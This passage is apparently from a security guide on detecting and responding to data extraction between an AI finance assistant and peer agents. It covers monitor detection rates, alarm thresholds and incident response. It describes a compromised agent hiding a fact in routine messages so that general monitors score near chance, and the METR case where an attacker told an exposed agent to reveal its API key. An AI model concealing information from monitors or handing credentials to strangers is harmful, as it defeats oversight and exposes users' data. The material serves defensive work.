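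A running total is only as good as the check that finds the facts. In the example, a check that recognised 18% of disclosures, like AgentLeak's search for markers and patterns, would find about four of the 24 facts. It would report a total of roughly 17%, and the alarm would never go off. A check that recognised 93.4% would find about 22 facts and report 90%. (The AgentLeak rates are for whole passages, not individual facts, so this is only an illustration.)

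### Results from published monitors

The AgentLeak study also provides the most directly usable figures on how well such checks work. Besides the detection rates already mentioned, El Yagoubi and colleagues report how the judge did on its own and how often the simpler searches raised false alarms:

| Check | Leaks detected | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
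| Markers and patterns, such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

One of these figures is doubtful. If the combined detector raises an alarm whenever any of its parts does, it can't flag fewer harmless passages than the judge alone. The paper's text gives 4.8% for the judge too, which would make more sense.

The judge scores each passage for similarity to a protected value and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold makes a big difference. The first three columns below come from the study's tuning set, and the last two are calculations that assume the judge's errors are independent.

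| Threshold | Leaks missed | Harmless passages flagged | At least one false alarm in eight harmless replies | Three leaking replies all missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8% | 12.4% | 65% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.72 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 33% | 0.04% |
| 0.80 | 14.6% | 2.1% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | 21.3% | 1.2% | 9% | 1.0% |

The researchers chose 0.72, which is sensible for a filter that has to stop each leaking reply, but an alarm that misses one leak can still catch a later one in the same session. At 0.85 the judge misses about a fifth of individual leaks. If its errors were independent, it would miss all three leaks in only about one in a hundred sessions with three leaking replies, and it would flag far fewer honest sessions. The errors won't be independent, though, because a judge that misses one vague hint will probably miss the next. The tuning set was also small, with only 200 passages,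 all in English, so a company whose customers write in other languages would have to choose its own threshold.

Exact matching may do better in some systems than AgentLeak's 18% suggests. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) extended 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios to runs of 20 steps with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The search found exact or structured matches in 57.5% of 122,220 checks, each covering one channel. That figure leaves out the leaks the search missed, so it isn't a detection rate. But it suggests that some models copy protected values often enough that this kind of search, which takes little compute, is worth running first.

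Monitoring is much harder if the company's own agent is compromised and hides information in its messages. Pandey and colleagues tested this with a small model that concealed one yes-or-no fact in each routine message. They measured how well a monitor could tell this sender's messages from an honest sender's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. General-purpose monitors scored 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor given the exact hiding method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16.

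The improvement from 0.645 to 0.972 further supports judging a whole conversation instead of single messages. But the company can't count on knowing the method in advance, and even that monitor could barely detect a second kind of sender in the same study. Restricting messages to a form with fixed fields worked better, leaving at most 0.028 bits of information about the hidden fact. Adding such a form is therefore more worthwhile than adding another monitor when an agent hides information deliberately.

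The finance assistant's disclosures are easier to detect, because it answers honestly and has no reason to disguise them. AgentLeak's figures are closer to its situation, but they come from labelled passages, not from a peer asking a series of questions. The company can get better figures by running the saved conversations from its own disclosure tests through the monitor, including those with the prying test peer and those with the honest one. It can then count how many of each raise an alarm and after how many replies.

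### Showing the exchange to the user

The customer may notice things that a monitor can't, because she knows that her request for market news didn't mention her flat. Palo Alto Networks recommends showing users the agent's actions as they happen, for example by displaying its tool calls, a live log or a visual sign that a remote agent has sent instructions.

A bank-style app should show customers a short summary, such as "The research firm asked 8 questions. We shared: topic, period, your holdings." Few customers would read a full log, and it would show tool names and parameters to anyone with an account. As with approval requests, the harness, not the model, should write the summary, using its own records.

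Such a line can list only the disclosures the checks detected. The number of questions doesn't depend on the checks, so the line should include it even when the list of shared data is empty. A customer who sees eight questions about a simple market summary can report it if the app gives her a button to do so.

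## Judging an alarm and responding to it

Suppose the finance assistant has 20,000 exchanges a day with peer agents, counting everything two agents send each other during one task as one exchange. A compromised peer extracts information in two of them. The company's monitor catches 90% of extractions and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest exchanges. On an average day, it raises 1.8 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

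### Why a good monitor raises mostly false alarms

The monitor is right about 99% of honest exchanges, but there are about 10,000 honest exchanges for every extraction. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

`P(E|A) = P(E) × P(A|E) / (P(E) × P(A|E) + P(H) × P(A|H))`

`E` is an extraction, `H` an honest exchange and `A` an alarm. `P(A|E)` is the share of extractions that the monitor catches, and `P(A|H)` is its false-alarm rate. People often judge an alarm by these two rates and forget how rare extractions are, which `P(E)` measures. This mistake is the *base-rate fallacy*.

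Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through a similar case for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about 66% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. At the lower rate, a more realistic detector that caught 70% of intrusions would do only slightly worse, with 58% of its alarms real.

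The false-alarm rate also matters more than the detection rate for the finance company. The table compares the original monitor with two improved versions and a canary. The canary catches half of all extractions but raises only one false alarm per 100,000 honest exchanges.

| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
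| Catches every extraction | 2.0 | 200 | 1.0% |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 1.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Canary | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% |

The company would need to see about 300,000 honest exchanges (15 days of traffic) without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the canary is this reliable.

The original monitor's 1% false-alarm rate may be too low. The best method in the AgentLeak study flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 960 false alarms a day even if every exchange had only one reply.

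The company also doesn't know how often extractions happen. If there were two a month instead of two a day, only 0.03% of the original monitor's alarms and about 14% of the canary's would be real. The canary would still be useful, because someone could easily check its seven alarms a month.

The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that no extraction occurred. Only about one in 99,000 exchanges without an alarm is an extraction, but mainly because extractions are rare. The monitor would still miss about 73 extractions a year.

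### Combining signals

Combining several weak signals is easier with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an exchange is an extraction are 1 to 9,999. Each signal multiplies these odds by its *likelihood ratio*:

`likelihood ratio = share of extractions that trigger it / share of honest exchanges that trigger it`

The original monitor, which checks the text of messages, has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. This raises the odds to 90 to 9,999, which is a probability of 0.9%, as before.

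Suppose a second check flags exchanges with unusually many rounds of questions. It catches 60% of extractions and flags 1% of honest exchanges, so its ratio is 60. If both checks raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the odds of an extraction are 5,400 to 9,999, a probability of about 35%. A third check looks for a call to `read_profile` during a market summary, which happens in 40% of extractions and 0.5% of honest exchanges, so its ratio is 80. If it also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the other two, the probability rises to about 98%.

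However, the company misses more extractions if it waits for several signals:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Extractions caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or number of rounds | 96% | 398 | 0.5% |
| Text alone | 90% | 200 | 0.9% |
| Text and number of rounds | 54% | 2 | 35% |
| Text, number of rounds and `read_profile` | 22% | 0.01 | 98% |

These figures assume the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A long honest exchange has many rounds and also gives the text monitor more replies to misjudge. If the text monitor flagged 10% of the long honest exchanges instead of 1%, the third rule would raise about 20 false alarms a day, and only 5% of its alarms would be real. The developers should run the whole rule on saved honest conversations and count the alarms, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

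The absence of a signal also lowers the odds that an extraction occurred, but often not by much. The canary misses half of all extractions, so the odds only halve when it doesn't appear. That isn't enough reason to dismiss other strong signs.

### Setting the threshold by the possible harm

A 1% chance that a reply contains the account-service token is much more serious than a 1% chance that it contains a parameter name. Let `p` be the probability that an alarm is real, `L` the loss if the information gets out and `C` the cost of blocking an honest exchange. Blocking has an expected cost of `(1 − p) × C`, and sending the reply has an expected cost of `p × L`. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

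`p > C / (C + L)`

Suppose blocking an honest exchange costs the company two euros, mainly because a customer doesn't get her summary. With invented losses for three items, the thresholds are:

| Information in the reply | Loss if it gets out | Block if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts from a tool schema | €200 | 1% |
| A customer's date of birth | €5,000 | 0.04% |
| Account-service token | €1,000,000 | 0.0002% |

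At 0.9%, the harness should block a reply that may contain the date of birth or the token, but it can send the one with the schema facts. The amounts are rough guesses, and the company may not be able to improve them much. But the date of birth would still be worth protecting at 0.9% even if losing it cost only €250.

### Blocking, pausing or reviewing

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing 202 alarms a day would take about 34 hours, so the company would need at least four people to find two extractions. Those people would probably also stop taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson considers even a 50% share of false alarms too high for most operators. He bases this on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, but found no experiments on people who respond to computer intrusions.

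The abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

At the finance company, the harness should block a reply automatically if it contains an exact copy of a token or a canary. Such a match is rarely a false alarm, and a person might take too long to respond. Blocking also makes sense for a weaker alarm if the loss would be permanent and the peer can do its job without the information. The harness can then send the form with fixed fields instead, so the customer still gets a general summary.

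Pausing is better when the information might be necessary for the task, such as the holdings in a risk calculation. The harness holds the reply while a second check runs or the customer decides whether to approve it.

If the possible loss is small or mostly reversible, as when a reply reveals two facts about a schema, the harness can send the reply and leave the alarm for later review. One person could review these alarms each morning, grouped by peer, and would notice if the same research firm appeared in thirty of them.

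Reviewers should handle alarms in order of risk, not in the order they arrive. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends ranking incidents this way. It lists possible factors, including the importance of the affected system, the effect on data, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. An alarm about a token that someone may be using now should come before one about a tool schema that leaked yesterday.

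Automatic responses need limits too. If all customers' sessions shared one token, a false alarm that revoked it would stop the assistant for everyone, and `C` would be far more than two euros. If each task had its own token, a false alarm would interrupt only one customer.

### A stolen key that went unnoticed for three weeks

In March 2026, an attacker got an API key from an AI agent by asking for it. The key belonged to METR, an AI research non-profit, which later published an account of the theft (METR, 2026).

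One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to the organisation's sensitive data, but the server held a key to the organisation's general account with an AI company, which gave access to public models. The researcher controlled the agents through a dashboard, deliberately made accessible from the internet behind a Google login. An AI model had written much of the dashboard's code. A flaw silently switched off the login check, and for several days anyone could use the dashboard.

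METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of recently registered websites for words related to language models and agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker told an agent to reveal its API key, then added an SSH key, a separate login credential for returning to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits. The AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no direct loss of money.

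That is nearly $29,000 worth of credits a day, and METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Staff were used to heavy use of models and to large numbers of odd error messages, many of them spurious, from their own large evaluations.
2. The internal usage dashboard didn't show all users the data on requests that had exceeded the usage limits.
3. The credits were free, so there was no natural spending ceiling, and at the time nobody could set a limit on this kind of key.

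The first reason is close to Axelsson's prediction about people who see too many false alarms. In a contrasting case, Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports the account of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Someone used their key for two days and ran up a bill of $82,314. The daily amount was only about 40% higher than in the first case, but the theft was obvious because the bill was so far above the developers' normal spending.

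The finance company could have the same problem if its assistant's normal use varies a lot. It can match every use of a credential with a task in the harness's log, as well as looking for unusually high use. A thief's requests would have no matching task, even on a busy day.

Once METR staff realised that the extra use didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk and replaced every credential on it. They also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and alerted the AI company. Their security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. The investigation found no compromise beyond the one API key.

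Afterwards, the organisation tightened its rules about putting its credentials on outside devices and introduced a security review for apps that researchers make public. It also extended its monitoring, worked to remove meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where possible.

The attacker was an outsider who gave instructions through an exposed dashboard, not a peer agent asking questions during a task. METR doesn't report which model the agent used or how many attempts the attacker needed. The case shows that an agent may give up a real key when a stranger asks for it, but it provides little evidence of how often a peer would succeed.

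### The order of the response

When the finance company confirms an extraction, it should end the session, preserve the logs, revoke and reissue any exposed credentials, trace the information and warn the people affected. The first two steps are the same for every loss. The others depend on what the peer received:

| Loss | Revoke or change | Trace | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-service token | Revoke it and issue a new one after fixing the leak | Every use since the leak | The account-service team, and customers whose data someone read |
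| Conversation or personal details | Change the checks that rely on the leaked details | Which customers and which details | The customers, and perhaps the data-protection authority |
| Tool schema | Add missing access checks, remove unneeded parameters | Which facts, across all sessions | Staff whose teams or systems it names |
| System instructions and other configuration | Replace exposed codes, and any credentials found there | Which rules, codes and addresses | Operators of connected agents named there |

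To end the session, the harness should stop sending messages to the peer. Cancelling the A2A task isn't enough, because a malicious peer can ignore the cancellation. The peer may also have open tasks with other customers' sessions, which the harness should pause. The harness should also withhold the peer's finished summary from the assistant and isolate anything the peer's messages added to the assistant's long-term memory, because both could contain injected instructions.

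Most companies should stop the exchange, but a company could instead keep the peer talking to learn more about the attack, perhaps by connecting it to a copy of the assistant that holds only canaries. Nelson and colleagues write that some organisations move attackers to a similar isolated environment. They recommend consulting the legal department first, and warn that waiting to cut off an attacker can give the attacker time to reach other systems.

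The first step in preserving the logs is to turn off automatic deletion. If the company deletes message text after a month, evidence from the start of a slow extraction may soon be lost. Investigators need the records from the harness, the credential broker and the account service, along with the peer's AgentCard and the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use at the time. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to protect the integrity of this evidence, restrict access to it and record what the investigators do.

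### Revoking and reissuing credentials

Revoking a token shouldn't wait until someone has copied the logs. Within seconds, the harness can end the session, stop the deletion of logs and ask the login server to revoke the token.

The company has to revoke every credential that may also have leaked and could produce a new token, including the refresh token and any original token that the broker exchanged for a narrower one. A developer should then check that the revocation works by presenting the old token to the account service, which should refuse it. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the login server still considers it valid. If the account service works this way, it needs its own list of revoked tokens.

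The company should fix the leak before it issues a new token. If a tool still prints tokens in its error messages, the new token will end up in the session history too. In the March theft, replacing only the API key might not have been enough, because the attacker could have used the SSH key to return to the server and look for the new API key.

Next, investigators search the account service's log for the old token's fingerprint. They separate the broker's requests from those made elsewhere, and list the accounts the thief read and the orders the thief placed. They should also review the broker's requests, because a peer may have persuaded the assistant to make some of them.

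If the research agent shared a credential with another service, the company should replace that credential too. It should give the research agent a new credential only if it decides to reconnect the agent.

### Tracing what the peer received

Investigators should read the messages the assistant sent as well as the monitor's list of disclosures, because the monitor may have missed paraphrases. They should also read the peer's earlier sessions and those of other agents run by the same firm. Nelson and colleagues warn that investigators who search superficially can underestimate an incident and let it continue on other systems. If the research agent changed after an August update, for example, the search should go back at least that far.

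Finding out where the information went next is harder, because the finance company can't see the research firm's systems. If the firm is honest and someone took over its agent, it may share its logs and find the web page or stolen account behind the attack. The finance company should contact a person at the firm by phone or email, because an attacker might control the agent's replies. If the firm itself is the attacker, its answers can't be trusted, and the remaining evidence would be attempts to use a leaked token or canary, and perhaps fraud against customers.

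The company should also check its shared channels and other agents' memories, because an internal agent may have copied the assistant's answer into a ticket that other agents can still read.

Some warnings will come from outside. METR learned from a tip-off in May 2026 that attackers were targeting it, and an independent researcher told METR about a flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents and taking their reports seriously. An honest research firm might be the first to notice that its agent has been collecting other companies' data.

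### What to do about leaked schemas and conversations

The company can't revoke a schema, but it can make the stolen copy less useful. It should add any missing permission check for `desk_override` first, then change the approval limit and replace any canaries in the leaked text.

The names in the schema are harder to change, and outsiders may now use them, so the duty desk should confirm unusual requests by calling the colleague who supposedly sent them. If the system instructions contained a code for premium customers, staff should stop accepting that code as proof.

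After a conversation leaks, the company can ask an honest research firm to delete its copy and confirm this in writing, although the company can't check whether every copy is gone. It can also stop accepting the customer's date of birth as proof of identity, and require an extra check before anyone changes her contact details or withdraws money.

The warning to the customer should be specific enough for her to know what to look out for, unlike "Some of your data may have been affected." It should explain that an outside firm's software received details of her holdings and her plan to buy a flat, and that someone might pose as the seller's lawyer. It should also advise her to confirm any new payment details by calling a number she already has.

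### When the company has to report a leaked conversation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers leaks of personal data. Under the current rule, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, a company must report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

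The two thresholds lead to different duties in the invented example:

| What the research agent received | Probable duty under the current rules |
|---|---|
| The schema of `place_order`, with no customer data | No report under the GDPR |
| "The reader is a beginner", with nothing to identify her | Probably no report |
| The customer's name and holdings | Report to the authority; telling her depends on how serious the risk is |
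| Her name, date of birth, holdings and plan to buy a flat | Report to the authority and tell her |

These are judgements about an invented case, and the company should get legal advice about a real one. Removing the customer's name may not be enough to avoid the duty, because an account number or an unusual combination of holdings could still identify her.

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. An unreviewed alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real probably doesn't count as awareness, but a reviewer's confirmation probably does. The company should record when each alarm arrived and when someone confirmed it. It can send the authority an initial report before it finishes tracing the data, and add details later.

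The EU may soon relax these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* explains that the first change would make the threshold for telling the authority the same as the one for telling individuals. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

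This is only a negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position. Until a new law applies, the company should plan for the current 72-hour deadline and lower threshold.

A financial company in the EU may also have to report the incident under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and its contracts may require it to warn business partners. Companies with customers outside the EU have to check the laws there. Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whom to notify and when.

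### Reconnecting the peer

Before the assistant works with the research agent again, the developers should replay the peer's questions from the incident against a copy of the assistant that contains canaries. They should also try different wordings, because a fix might block only the original questions.

While responding to its May incident, METR made the mistake of turning a public service back on without noticing that it had a flaw that exposed unpublished data. It had shut that service down a few days earlier, along with nearly all its other public services, while it investigated the attackers. The evidence doesn't suggest that the attackers found the flaw, and they didn't try to access the service again.
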